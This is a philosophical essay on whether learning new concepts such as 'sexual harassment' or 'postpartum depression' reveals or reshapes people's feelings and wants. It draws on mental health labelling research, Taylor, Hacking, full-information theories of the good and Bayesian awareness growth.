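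The groups also had a drawback. Joel and Yarimi (2014), in *Consciousness-Raising in a Gender Conflict Group*, summarize a 1973 account by Brodsky, in which members often first became angry with employers, lovers and old friends who went on behaving in the same chauvinistic ways. Later they gained strength and took up new roles. On a mood questionnaire, the anger would probably count as a deterioration. The members might reply that they had good reason to be angry and had only just found out. Justified anger can still make a woman's life worse, for instance if she loses her job over it.

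### Can a name do harm?

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the way harm-related concepts, such as abuse, bullying and trauma, gradually broaden. They can spread "vertically" to milder cases or "horizontally" to cases of a different kind, as when people count emotional neglect as trauma. In *Concept creep and the calibration of harm* (2026), Haslam and Tse argue that this expansion has reduced stigma and encouraged people to seek help. They think it may also make serious mental illness seem trivial and lead people to misdiagnose themselves.

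The evidence that concepts have expanded is uneven. In their account of it, Haslam and Tse originally wrote that a study by Xiao and colleagues found vertical creep in "anxiety" and "depression" after controlling for an important confounding factor. Their published correction says only that the study found a confounding factor that may obscure such creep. They say that this and two other errors do not affect the broad conclusions of the research. But in *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm*, a commentary in the same issue, Sandra and Inzlicht (2026) cite the Xiao study as evidence that both concepts have expanded, and the correction casts doubt on that use of the study.

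"Sexual harassment" did not simply expand, since the courts gave it a narrower meaning than the women in Ithaca had.

In *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* (2020), Jones and McNally randomly assigned participants to materials that presented trauma either narrowly, as only exceptionally severe events, or broadly, as almost anything distressing. Everyone then watched a short film clip involving a mutilated corpse. According to Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues' review of 11 experiments, *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts* (2026), those of the 293 participants given the broad concept were more likely to call watching the clip a trauma when asked at least 48 hours after the film. But they reported no more distress or other post-traumatic symptoms than the others, either straight after the film or at the follow-up.

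In an earlier version of *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?*, Jones and McNally reported that people with broader beliefs about trauma felt stronger negative emotions. This is only a correlation. People who are easily upset may come to hold the broader concept because so many things upset them. The random assignment avoids this problem, and with it the researchers found an effect on the label but not on the symptoms. The experiment is still a limited test, since an upsetting film is very different from most real traumas and the researchers did not follow people for months or years.

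Several other experiments in the review had similar results:

- One had 654 participants, some of whom saw an invented social media post that presented anxiety as normal and common. They were more likely to say that they might have an anxiety disorder, now or later, than those who saw a post presenting it as rare and severe, but they reported no more anxiety.
- People who read that food addiction was scientifically proven were more likely to diagnose themselves with it than people who read that it was a myth. They did not eat more or report more symptoms. This study had only 60 participants.
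- People who attended a workshop on undiagnosed ADHD in adults were more likely to diagnose themselves with ADHD than those who attended one on sleep, and the difference lasted at least a week. Their reported symptoms were no different.

The ADHD study is the most troubling because its researchers had excluded anyone who probably had the condition, so most of the self-diagnoses were false. The researchers also told another group that negative expectations can make people misread and worsen their symptoms, which halved the rate of false self-diagnosis immediately afterwards. People who teach the concept could therefore prevent some of these errors by also teaching how it can be misapplied.

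Foulkes and colleagues point out that some of these results show little more than that participants had read the materials. A person who has just read that trauma includes any distressing event, and then calls a distressing film a trauma, may only be using the word as instructed or trying to please the researcher. The experiments do show that it is fairly easy to change which label people use while their reported symptoms stay the same. The same caution applies to the benefits of a label, since a person who now says that she was harassed may be no better off for saying so.

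Reported symptoms did change when researchers gave people false information about themselves. In one study, participants answered a questionnaire, and a week later the researchers showed them their answers after secretly raising some of the distress scores. The participants accepted the false scores as their own, and after another week they rated those items higher than the unaltered ones. The researchers had in effect told participants how they felt, which goes further than giving them a concept.

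### Prevalence inflation and the replies to it

In 2023, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews made a broader proposal, the prevalence inflation hypothesis, to explain why reported mental health problems have risen in Western countries despite many efforts to raise awareness. In Britain, according to The Mental Elf's *Mental health awareness*, about one in five children and young people now has a probable disorder, compared with roughly one in ten in earlier surveys.

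On this hypothesis, awareness efforts contribute to the rise by helping some people recognize a genuine problem they had overlooked, as intended, and by leading others to class ordinary distress as a disorder. The label may then affect how these people behave. For example, someone who decides that her nerves are an anxiety disorder may avoid parties and presentations, lose practice at coping with them, and become more anxious.

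The experiments support the part about labels, but mostly not the part about worsening symptoms. The best evidence for worsening symptoms comes from schools. Foulkes and colleagues describe a trial of a mental health awareness programme in 153 schools, with 12,166 students. The programme worsened symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, and the effect was still present 9 to 12 months later. They also cite a review of school programmes based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, in which 9 per cent of all trials, but 33 per cent of the high-quality ones, found at least one negative effect. A trial that measures many outcomes has a fair chance of finding one bad result by luck, so the 33 per cent is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. On average, school programmes improve mental health slightly, and only for a short time.

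Many of these programmes supplied exercises as well as concepts, and nobody knows which did the harm. Students said that some exercises made them dwell on negative thoughts. Sandra and Inzlicht, who also co-wrote the review, think that a cycle of labelling, expectation and avoidance explains the harm, but they acknowledge that none of the long-term studies they cite tested for it.

Defenders of awareness campaigns have replied in different ways. The Mental Health Foundation's *Have we reached peak mental health awareness?* accepts that Foulkes has raised a real concern, but says the ultimate aim is to enable people to live well, not just to spot signs of distress. It notes that only 13 per cent of people say they live with good mental health. This suggests there is still a need, but a campaign can meet that need and still mislead some of the people it reaches.

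Cost of Living's *Mental health culture has not gone far enough* reports that new cases of common mental disorders in the UK rose from 55.9 to 76.9 per 1,000 person-years between 2000 and 2019. It also describes an older criticism that awareness campaigns treat distress as an individual medical problem and neglect the social conditions that cause it. If those conditions have got worse, some of the rise is real. We can't determine how much from the totals alone, because more distress and more labelling would both increase them.

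van Hulst, Groen-Blokhuis and colleagues, in *Are we over-pathologising young people's mental health?*, make a related criticism of diagnostic labels, which they think lead people to neglect the context of a young person's problems. They call this "disorderism". It is a reason not to apply findings about ADHD or anxiety directly to sexual harassment. A diagnosis places the problem in the person, while "sexual harassment" places it in someone else's conduct. A woman who wrongly concludes that she has an anxiety disorder may start to distrust her own ability to cope. If she wrongly concludes that a colleague has harassed her, she may lose a friend or accuse an innocent man, but she has no obvious reason to expect new symptoms. "Postpartum depression", as Sanford learned it, was unusual in doing some of both, since it included isolation among the causes.

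Others reply to Haslam by pointing to people whom the older, narrower concepts failed. All About Psychology's *Concept Creep* reports clinical psychologist Erin Parks's view that people in abusive situations who lacked the word "abuse" were more likely to blame themselves and less likely to see that they needed to escape. This fits what Kate Harps said at the Ithaca speak-out. But it is a clinician's judgement about the past, and no one can now make the comparison that would test it.

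Whether people fare better depends largely on whether the label is accurate and whether they can get help. Foulkes and colleagues imagine three people who see the same campaign about depression. The first correctly recognizes that she has depression and gets effective treatment. The second also recognizes it correctly but cannot get effective help. The third is in low spirits, wrongly decides that she is depressed, and may feel worse as a result. The average effect across the three might be zero, even though the campaign helped the first person a great deal.

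### Does the name help other people?

A name could help people other than the woman who first uses it, even if it does little for her own mood. *Sexual Harassment in Organizations* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received one complaint of sexual harassment in 1980, and nearly 6,000 by 1989. This rise is far too large to reflect a change in how men behaved. In the same decade the Commission issued its guidelines and the Supreme Court decided Vinson's case, so women had better reason to expect that a complaint would succeed. The 1980 figure also makes the rise look larger than it was, because Paulette Barnes and others had complained about such treatment in the 1970s as race or sex discrimination, when officials had no category of sexual harassment in which to count their complaints.

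The rise therefore suggests that the name and the law together gave many women a way to complain. It doesn't show how many won, or what the name would have achieved without the law.

Mental health campaigns provide somewhat better comparisons, because they reached some places more than others. Foulkes and colleagues cite research on Beyond Blue, an Australian campaign about depression that began in 2000. People's ability to recognize disorders from short descriptions improved more in states where more people knew of the campaign. In Ontario, mental health visits by people aged 10 to 24 rose in the two months after the Canadian campaign Bell Let's Talk spread on Twitter in February 2012. This is evidence that spreading a concept leads people to recognize a condition and look for help, but not that they recovered.

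Labels can also spread from person to person. A study of over 700,000 young people found that those who had a ninth-grade classmate with a diagnosed mental disorder were more likely to be diagnosed with one later. The study could not determine whether these students had learned to recognize problems they already had, which would be a benefit, or had been affected by their classmates' distress, which would be a harm.

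A concept that spreads too far may help people less. Foulkes and colleagues cite experiments in which people took terms such as "trauma" and "bullying" less seriously once they covered more. If the same is true of "sexual harassment", a woman with a serious complaint is better off if other people don't use the phrase for minor annoyances.

A woman can benefit from other people having the concept even if she never uses the label herself. Wilson and Miller recommend that police, colleges and doctors ask about specific acts without using the words "rape" and "sexual assault". Whoever writes the questions needs the concept to decide which acts to ask about, but the woman answering only has to say what happened. Her doctor can then learn that she may need treatment, even if she still thinks of the incident as a miscommunication.

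## Does a new concept reveal what a person felt or change it?

Kate Harps, the secretary at the Ithaca speak-out, said she was only now beginning to feel that the fault lay with men like her boss. She may have resented him all along without admitting it, or the resentment may have been new that afternoon. The surveys show that harassed women did worse whether or not they used the label, so these women were certainly suffering. But the surveys don't show exactly what the women felt, so we can't use them to decide between the two possibilities.

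On the discovery view, the experience was already one of harassment, anger or depression, and the concept lets the person see that. On the constitution view, the concept partly makes the feeling what it is. If a procedure gives someone new concepts and then works out what she wants, the discovery view suggests it will find wants she already had, while the constitution view suggests it will partly create them.

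An imaginary case helps to compare them. Ruth is a clerk in an insurance office in 1981. A senior colleague who decides her hours rests his hand on her back or waist whenever he stops at her desk. This makes her uneasy, and she has started taking the long way to the filing room, but she tells herself he is just friendly. She has heard the phrase "sexual harassment" and thinks it means a boss demanding sex. At a union meeting she learns that it also covers unwelcome touching. She thinks about her colleague, feels wronged, and wants the firm to do something.

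A defender of the discovery view would say Ruth was angry with him for months and mistook her anger for awkwardness, much as a patient can mistake heart trouble for indigestion. On this view, her detours to the filing room were a symptom of the anger. Fürst's model fits this view quite well, since the victim has the experience first and then looks for a concept that others can use. A defender of the constitution view would say Ruth's unease was not yet a definite emotion. It could have become embarrassment or pity for a lonely man, and it became anger because of what she learned at the meeting. The detours fit this view equally well.

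### Feelings and the words for them

The philosopher Charles Taylor defends a moderate version of the constitution view in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971). He thinks what a situation means to someone depends partly on what she can contrast it with, and that her language supplies many of the contrasts. He then rejects two simple accounts of how feelings relate to the words for them.

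Taylor argues that words do more than label feelings that would be there anyway. He says that people who acquire a subtler vocabulary of the emotions often come to have subtler emotions, as well as better descriptions of them. A powerful novel may give a reader a picture of an emotion she had not been aware of. Afterwards, nobody can say exactly how much of the change is in her ability to notice the emotion and how much is in her ability to feel it.

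The second account is that thinking we feel something makes it true. Taylor rejects this because we can't make just any description of ourselves true by adopting it. Ruth could not turn her unease into gratitude just by calling it gratitude. People also gladly accept some descriptions of themselves that others may reasonably judge self-deceiving or wrong.

Taylor concludes that a person can understand herself more or less clearly, as the discovery view says, but that understanding herself more clearly changes what she feels. He calls human beings self-interpreting animals, because their understanding of their feelings is part of what those feelings are.

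The example of the novel only weakly supports this, because a reader who had often felt the emotion without noticing it would also find that the novel enriched her life. A better argument starts from Taylor's claim, summarized in *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals*, that emotions include evaluations. Indignation, for example, includes the thought that someone has done wrong. If Ruth did not have that thought before the meeting, she may have been upset, but she was not indignant.

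In the experiments on mental health labels, people who received a broad concept of trauma were more likely to call an upsetting film traumatic, but they reported no more distress. This is good reason to doubt that a new label reliably changes how bad people feel. But Taylor's claim is mainly about what kind of feeling they have, which the researchers did not set out to measure. Ruth might give the same distress score before and after the meeting, even if she was uneasy at first and indignant later.

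### Looping and the past

The philosopher Ian Hacking's "Making Up People" (*London Review of Books*, 2006) describes a "looping effect" in which people react to being classified, their reactions change what they are like, and experts then have to revise the classification. His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. At first patients had two or three personalities, as their doctors expected. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists were trying to bring out more. Many patients also produced memories of childhood abuse once their therapists believed that abuse caused the condition.

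Hacking distinguishes two claims about a new kind of person. The first is that no people of that kind existed before a certain date. The second is that this was not yet "a way to be a person", because nobody experienced herself like that or dealt with friends, employers and doctors on that basis. He thinks both claims are true of multiple personality in 1955, but only the second is true of high-functioning autism in 1950. A few people had probably grown out of the worst difficulties of autism by then, but they could not live as high-functioning autistic people because nobody had the idea.

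Sexual harassment is more like autism in this respect. Bosses were harassing women in 1950, but no woman could think of herself as a sexually harassed employee, or present herself to a personnel office as one. Looping may well have followed once women could do so. If Ruth's firm posts rules against touching and the men mostly obey them, younger clerks may come to expect not to be touched, and feel indignant at a hand on the back that only made Ruth uneasy. The concept will then have changed what women feel, but we can't infer from that whether Ruth was already angry.

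Parts of a condition may not respond to classification. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) contrasts "interactive" kinds, whose members react to being classified, with "indifferent" kinds, whose members do not. He suggests that autism could be both. If it is fundamentally a neurological disorder, the disorder will be the same whatever we call it, while autistic children and their families change in response to the diagnosis. Similarly, Wendy Sanford's hormones would have behaved the same way whether or not she had gone to MIT, but her self-blame, by her own account, changed that evening.

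Hacking also asks what happens when people apply a new concept to their own past. The modern idea of child abuse dates from around 1960, when doctors in Denver began to use it. Many adults later concluded that they had been abused as children. Some had always known exactly what was done to them and could now talk about it. Others came to see an event as abusive though they had not consciously experienced it that way at the time. Hacking describes two extreme positions on this second group. One is that the event was always abusive, whatever anyone thought at the time. The other is that it was not evil in its day, though doing the same thing now would be wrong. He adopts neither. He says that the consciousness of people in this group is "not raised but changed", and that they feel their old experiences anew as well as redescribing them.

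In *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), Hacking had argued for a more radical claim, which he called the indeterminacy of the past. He drew on Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. A man working a pump handle intends to pump water but not to contract particular muscles, which he may never have heard of. Hacking inferred that nobody can intentionally do something under a description that does not yet exist. If we later apply that description to what someone did, there may be no definite fact about whether it fits.

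*Multiple Personality Disorder Literature and the Politics of Memory* (Stewart and Dumouchel, 2020) rejects this thesis. *Historical Ontology*, a review in Metapsychology, argues that Hacking misreads Anscombe. On the review's reading, her point was that someone who greets a friend by waving performs one action that we can describe in several ways. If so, a later description can still be true of the original action.

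Whether a new concept applies to an earlier act depends on whether the concept requires a particular intention. Lying requires an intention to deceive, but people can infect others without meaning to. A surgeon in 1840 who went from a corpse to a patient without washing his hands may have infected her, though neither of them knew about bacteria. Sexual harassment doesn't require a particular intention either, at least as the Supreme Court treated it in Mechelle Vinson's case, where the question was whether she had welcomed her supervisor's advances. Ruth's colleague could therefore have harassed her without thinking of it as harassment.

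But not every later concept fits the past. Hacking discusses a writer who called the explorer Alexander Mackenzie both a racist and a child molester. Hacking accepts the first charge, since Mackenzie believed that white people were superior and would hardly have denied being a racist if someone had explained the term neutrally. He rejects the second because, although Mackenzie married a fourteen-year-old when he was 48, the British age of consent was then 12 and there is no evidence that he forced or mistreated her. Whether Hacking is right depends on what Mackenzie did and what "molester" means, not on what his wife would have felt if she had known the word.

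### Making up one's mind

Taylor and Hacking do not fully explain why describing a feeling should change it, when describing a rock does not. Most philosophers since Descartes have believed that knowing one's own mind is very different from knowing the external world, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) reports little agreement about what the difference is. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, suggests that we can ask two questions about our own attitudes, and that answering one of them can change the attitude.

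A theoretical question is about the state I am already in, and I answer it by discovering something, perhaps from evidence about how I have been behaving. I answer a deliberative question by settling something, such as what to do next or what to think about my chances of arriving on time. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes it will rain, she will usually look at the sky rather than examine herself. Moran calls it transparency when she answers a question about her belief by answering one about the weather, and he calls the resulting answer an avowal. It has a special authority because she is making up her mind and taking responsibility for the result, whereas her neighbour can only predict what she believes.

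Ruth can ask either question about her anger. She can notice that she takes the long way round and conclude she must be angrier than she thought. Or she can consider whether her colleague has wronged her. The concept of harassment gives her new reasons to think he has: he never touches his own boss like that, and she can't easily object because he decides her hours. If she becomes angry for these reasons, her anger results partly from her answer. Moran thinks a person's interpretation of her own emotion can change it because she is asking both questions, and that theoretical inquiry alone would not change it.

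This explains less about anger than about belief. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd (a puzzle known as Moore's paradox), whereas "He wronged me, but I'm not angry" makes sense. Ruth might also decide that her colleague did nothing wrong and still tense up whenever he comes near. Moran allows for such cases because he denies that transparency is a logical requirement. Sometimes a person has to find out about her attitude from the evidence.

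She can also ask one question to avoid the other. If Ruth says that she just isn't an angry person, she treats her character as a fact and need not decide whether her colleague was in the wrong. If she declares that she has put the whole thing behind her, she may be ignoring the detours she still makes. Moran connects such evasions with what Sartre called bad faith.

### What was already true of Ruth

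The discovery view is right about much of Ruth's case. Her colleague repeatedly put his hand on her waist, which he didn't do to his boss, and he could cut her hours. She was less free to tell him to stop than he would have been in her place. None of this depended on which concepts she had. If sexual harassment is unwelcome touching by someone with power over the person's job, he was already harassing her before the meeting. Her unease made his touching unwelcome, whether or not she was angry.

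It is harder to say whether she was angry. Her memory is not much help, because she now remembers the touching as harassment. Hacking discusses a similar problem with Diana Russell's survey of sexual abuse in San Francisco. Russell chose female interviewers whom she had made especially sensitive to abuse within families, and she concluded that about half the city's women had suffered sexual abuse. Such interviewers may help a woman report what she had hidden or overlooked, but they may also persuade her to see an event in a new way. A diary from Ruth's first months in the office would be better evidence. If she had written "I could have slapped him", she was probably angry at the time.

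Suppose Ruth had written only "wish he wouldn't". On the discovery view, she was either angry or not, and we cannot find out which. A defender of the constitution view may say that there is nothing to find out, because her feeling had not yet taken a definite form. The constitution view is more plausible for indignation than for simpler kinds of anger, which a person can feel without any clear thought about right and wrong. But Ruth could have been indignant without the concept of harassment. Carmita Wood knew at sixteen, without the phrase "sexual harassment", that her boss had done something wrong and dangerous. Ruth could have thought that her colleague was taking liberties, as women had thought about such men for generations. If she did, the union meeting may have redirected her existing anger from the man's bad manners to his use of his position.

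Most of what Ruth now wants done is new. Before, she wanted him to keep his hands to himself, but she did not want the firm to investigate a case of sexual harassment. Ten years earlier she could not have wanted that, because firms had no such procedure. Taylor makes a similar point about negotiation. He reports that traditional Japanese villages aimed at unanimity and had no place for two parties bargaining for opposed aims. He argues that because such a village lacked the words for our kind of bargaining, it also lacked the practice. A harassment complaint is also a practice that people can take part in only once they have some concepts for it.

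### Wants that oppression has shaped

Ruth's wish for an investigation grew out of a feeling she already had. Some feminists hoped for a deeper change, in which women would stop wanting what male power had taught them to want. *Radical Feminism and the Politics of Desire* (O'Shea, 2025) examines how radical feminists of the late 1960s to the early 1980s thought about this, mainly in arguments over whether women should withdraw from relationships with men.

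Some of them held something like the discovery view. According to one slogan, all women are lesbians "except those who don't know it yet". The poet Adrienne Rich argued more cautiously that, since women do most of the caring for small children, the search for love may originally lead both sexes towards women. O'Shea finds this highly speculative and suspects wishful thinking. It is also hard to refute, because believers can explain away a woman's desire for men as something society forced on her.

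Others did not try to find or create new desires. The Leeds Revolutionary Feminist Group defined a political lesbian partly as a woman who does not have sex with men, and accepted that some women would be giving up something they enjoyed. They compared giving it up to boycotting South African apples. Roxanne Dunbar of Cell 16, a Boston group, thought sex was a conditioned need that women could unlearn, and presented celibacy as a kind of wholeness. A woman who still felt the need might find this wholeness hard to tell from repression.

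The critic Andrea Long Chu doubts that desire will obey political principles. O'Shea agrees that people can't change their desires on command, but thinks their desires may change if their surroundings do. In most societies men have had more chances to display their talents and win admiration. Sheila Jeffreys, who co-wrote the Leeds pamphlet, later argued that women-only spaces let women see one another being strong and entertaining, and so fall in love. One participant said that these spaces had "allowed thousands of us who were heterosexual to become lesbians". That is a supporter's claim, and women who were already attracted to women had more reason to go there. A woman who fell in love in such a place might say that she had changed, or that she had finally found out what she was like, but her testimony would not settle which was true.

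O'Shea's evidence about fear and dependence is more useful for judging a desire. Marilyn Friedman suggests that a woman may stop wanting to leave a violent partner when leaving is too dangerous, and may go on loving him. If a woman needs a man's income, she may confuse needing him with wanting him. In either case, part of her desire might disappear if she were safe and had money of her own. O'Shea recommends caution about such desires, but doesn't claim that they are unreal or that somebody else knows what the woman truly wants.

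O'Shea also argues that people need imagination, experiment and open discussion to work out what they want. The activist Amber Hollibaugh observed that far too many women can't think of an answer when asked about their sexual fantasies. Books and films can give them possibilities to consider, and trying something can show them whether they like it. Discussion can also shape desire, so O'Shea worries about groups that shame women for desires the group disapproves of. A woman in such a group may learn to report the approved desire or keep quiet.

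### What an extrapolation would report

Ellen Willis asked, "What would we choose if we had a real choice?" Yudkowsky similarly asks what people would want if they knew more. If new concepts and surroundings partly create our wants, anyone who answers either question is doing more than reporting wants that already existed.

Fred's case doesn't show this because he wants the diamond throughout. Learning that it is in box B changes only where he looks. Some of Ruth's wants are like that. If she only wants the touching to stop, a complaint is a means to an end she already had. But suppose her colleague moves to another branch before she can complain. If she still wants him or the firm to admit that he treated her badly, that is a further want, and she may not have had it before the meeting. An extrapolation that gave her the concept and then included this want would describe the woman she would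 become. Taylor noticed more generally that if someone accepts an account of her behaviour that is clearer than her own, her behaviour will change, so the account will no longer quite fit.

The best reply is that ordinary learning changes wants too. If Fred learns that the diamond belongs to his neighbour, he may stop wanting it. We would not say that he had secretly wanted to leave it alone all along, or that the information had tampered with his desires. Similarly, a woman who becomes angry when she finds out that a friend has lied to her may be entirely justified, even though her anger is new. So the constitution view gives us no reason to keep people from learning concepts, only a reason not to describe the result as what they wanted all along.

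Some changes also have the person's approval both before and after they happen. Sanford told her obstetrician about her crying because she wanted help, and she asked Doress-Worters "What was it?" Afterwards she was glad to know. Her later approval would not be enough by itself, since people who join a sect are often glad too. But her question shows that she wanted this kind of help before the concept could influence her. A woman who would have been horrified at the thought of losing her attraction to men, but was glad once she had lost it, would have approved of the change only afterwards.

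A person can approve beforehand only in fairly general terms, because she can't approve of a specific concept she doesn't yet have. Sanford wanted to know what was wrong with her, but she had not agreed in advance to any particular answer. Requiring approval beforehand could also fail some of the people who most need new concepts. If fear has made a woman stop wanting to leave a violent partner, it may also have made her stop wanting to learn anything that would revive that wish.

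## Does "if we knew more" include new concepts?

To work out what Ruth would have wanted before the union meeting if she had known more, we have to decide what to tell her. We could tell her only facts about her colleague, in words she already uses, or we could also teach her what "sexual harassment" covers. Moral philosophers have long used the same kind of question to define a person's good; Henry Sidgwick considered a version of it in the nineteenth century. They mostly discuss missing facts, as Yudkowsky does with Fred's boxes, but the details of their theories also matter for missing concepts.

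### Brandt's therapy and Railton's advisor

On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if fully informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing individual desires by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person, without a therapist, repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate moments. A smoker, for example, might picture a cancer ward each time he reaches for a cigarette. Brandt counts the desire to smoke as irrational if this process would extinguish it and rational if it would survive, even if other people think it foolish.

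Brandt limited the information to what the science of the person's day accepts and what publicly accessible evidence supports (discussed in Velleman 1988, *Brandt's Definition of Good*). This limit affects Fricker's two main examples differently. Wendy Sanford could probably have learned about postpartum depression under Brandt's test, because medical journals seem to have discussed it by 1969. Carmita Wood could have learned that other women had been through something similar, but not a concept that nobody had yet worked out.

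Brandt also wanted the information to be conveyed without evaluative language. "Sexual harassment" is arguably evaluative, since calling conduct harassment condemns it, while "postpartum depression" is less so. Brandt's test might therefore allow Sanford to be taught her concept but not allow Ruth to be taught hers. One way round this would be to teach Ruth a neutral version, such as "unwelcome sexual conduct by someone with power over one's job", and let her decide whether to condemn such conduct.

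In Peter Railton's 1986 account, we imagine an informed advisor, a version of the person who knows everything about himself and his circumstances and reasons without error. We ask what this advisor would want the actual person to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't realize it. Milk would upset his stomach further, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

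The advisor's wishes for himself don't count, because his situation is different. A fully informed Sanford would have had no reason to attend an evening course on women's health, since she would already know everything it taught. But she would have wanted the actual Sanford to go.

Like Fred, Lonnie presumably has the concept he needs. He knows what dehydration is but doesn't suspect that he is dehydrated. Railton's account could also cover someone who had never heard of dehydration, but the advisor would have to explain the concept before that person could understand the advice.

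### Velleman on describing the same facts

Velleman argues against Brandt that the same facts can be represented in different ways, with different effects on what a person wants. A patient may agree to an operation if he hears that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refuse if he hears that 10 in 100 die. Telling him to consider the information vividly doesn't settle which description he should consider, since either can be vivid.

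Ruth's colleague rests his hand on her back when he stops at her desk. Another true description of the same events is that he touches a junior clerk, who can't easily object, in a way he would never touch his boss. If Ruth thinks only of the first description, she may wish he were less clumsy, but the second may make her want the firm to stop him.

Brandt could reply that Ruth should consider both descriptions. This is sensible, but she can only do so if she understands both. Velleman's objection is therefore a problem even for someone who wants to give people facts and leave their concepts alone. Ruth has to be given the facts under some description, and using only the concepts she already has will influence what she wants, just as adding a new one would. We would still need a way to choose which concepts to add when several compete.

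### Would the informed person still be her?

People who learn a great deal may also come to care about different things. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as that between a religious and a secular life, where either choice will change what we value. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, sets out Rosati's two objections to full-information accounts.

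The first is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, but what her advisor wants for her may not. To understand how it feels to have a friend who keeps pointing out your faults, the advisor needs empathy. If the actual person has none, she may be unmoved by what her empathetic advisor wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would want him to.

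New concepts can widen this distance. If, a few years before the Ithaca speak-out, an informed version of Connie Korbel had advised the actual Korbel to stop treating men's advances as a game and complain, she might have found the advice prim and seen no reason to take it. Sanford's case is much less of a problem for full-information accounts because she was already looking for help.

Rosati's first objection depends on the claim that something can be good for a person in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for this claim and concludes that none succeeds. Even if the claim is right, Korbel evidently was capable of caring about harassment, since she came to the speak-out and testified. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies differently, by counting a person's ideals among her motivations.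 If a woman with little empathy wishes she had more, she already has some reason to listen to an advisor who has it. Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" also allows for such ideals.

Rosati's second objection is that a fully informed advisor is impossible. Such an advisor would have to compare, for example, a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of stubborn obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she already has a certain kind of personality. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

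Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown this to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts on which the person knows *everything* about her options. Rosati might accept an account on which the person knows only what she is capable of knowing.

That more modest account easily allows for new concepts. Sanford learned hers in one evening, and nothing in her story suggests that she became a different person. If we gave her every concept anyone has ever had, including those of a medieval nun and a Roman general, it would be much less clear whose wishes we were describing. Rosati's objections are therefore a good reason to limit how many concepts we supply, but not to withhold them all.

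### The argument for including concepts

The case for the wide reading of "knew more" can be put as a short argument:

1. Extrapolation should remove ignorance that distorts a person's wishes.
2. Lacking a concept can be ignorance of this kind.
3. So extrapolation should supply a concept when the lack of it distorts her wishes.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It doesn't require that we supply every concept, or tell the person that a concept applies to her.

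A defender of the facts-only reading could narrow the first premise and say that extrapolation should remove only ignorance of facts. Anyone can check that the diamond is in box B by opening the boxes, but a concept is neither true nor false, so there is nothing comparable to check. If we may add concepts without any such check, we could steer the person's wishes almost anywhere. This danger is real, but the facts-only procedure shares it, because someone has to choose which of the countless true facts to emphasize. A helper with an agenda can steer a person by telling her only true facts.

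The word "distorts" is more of a problem, because we need some way to tell a distorted wish from an undistorted one. We can't define the undistorted wish as whatever a person would want once she had the concept, because that assumes what the argument is meant to show. Fred's case avoids this circularity because he already wants the diamond, and his ignorance leads him to the wrong box. Similarly, Sanford already wanted to feel better, and her belief that she was simply inadequate misled her about how to do so. But Ruth's wish for the firm to admit that she was badly treated may be entirely new, and we can't tell from the first premise whether her earlier wishes were distorted because they didn't include it. The argument is therefore stronger when a missing concept frustrates an aim the person already has.

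Someone who accepts the first premise might reject the second, arguing that a person can lack a concept without being ignorant of anything. If I know the position of every tree on a hillside, I learn nothing more about the hillside when you teach me the word "copse". Similarly, we could tell Sanford everything about new mothers in words she already had.

But suppose we try to give her only the facts. One fact she would want to know is that postpartum depression is treatable. To avoid the unfamiliar term, we might tell her that many new mothers have a condition that includes low mood, irritability and a feeling of being unable to cope, that hormones and isolation help to cause it, and that doctors can treat it. If she understands this, she can recognize cases, expect them to have similar causes, and ask whether she has the condition herself. She then has the concept and lacks only the word,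 so a facts-only procedure that tells her enough will also supply the concept.

A defender of the narrow reading of "knew more" could insist on more scattered facts, such as that this mother cries in the afternoons and that one sleeps badly. Sanford could then know all of them and still not put them together. She might do so with more time, as the women in Ithaca did, and Yudkowsky's "thought faster" clause would give her that time. So even on the narrow reading, the extrapolation as a whole can include new concepts, but the person has to build them herself, and some will be beyond her. If Fürst is right that people acquire phenomenal concepts by having the experience, no list of facts will give a man who has always felt safe at work the concept that a frightened woman has.

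### Learning a fact and considering a new possibility

Probability theory makes the difference between the two kinds of ignorance more exact. In the usual Bayesian model, a person spreads a total probability of 1 over the hypotheses she has thought of. When she learns some evidence E, she changes the probability of each hypothesis H by conditionalization:

new P(H) = P(E given H) × old P(H) ÷ P(E)

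Conditionalization is a rule for shifting probability among hypotheses a person already has. It can't introduce a new one, because a hypothesis she has never considered has no old probability to multiply. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish this kind of learning, in which she learns that a proposition she had already entertained is true, from awareness growth, in which she comes to entertain propositions or concepts she was previously unaware of.

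In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose that when a person's awareness grows, she should keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities she had already considered. If she thought A twice as likely as B, she should still think so after she starts to consider C. If she later learned that C was false, ordinary conditionalization would restore her original probabilities, so the rule resembles Bayesian learning in reverse.

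An invented example shows how much this can matter. A woman's boss has treated her in a way that upset her. She puts a probability of 0.6 on "I misread him" and 0.4 on "bad luck". Three colleagues then each tell her that he has treated them the same way. Suppose that, under either hypothesis, the reports are independent and each had a probability of 0.1. All three together then had a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, under both. Since the two hypotheses make the evidence equally unlikely, the three reports leave her probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

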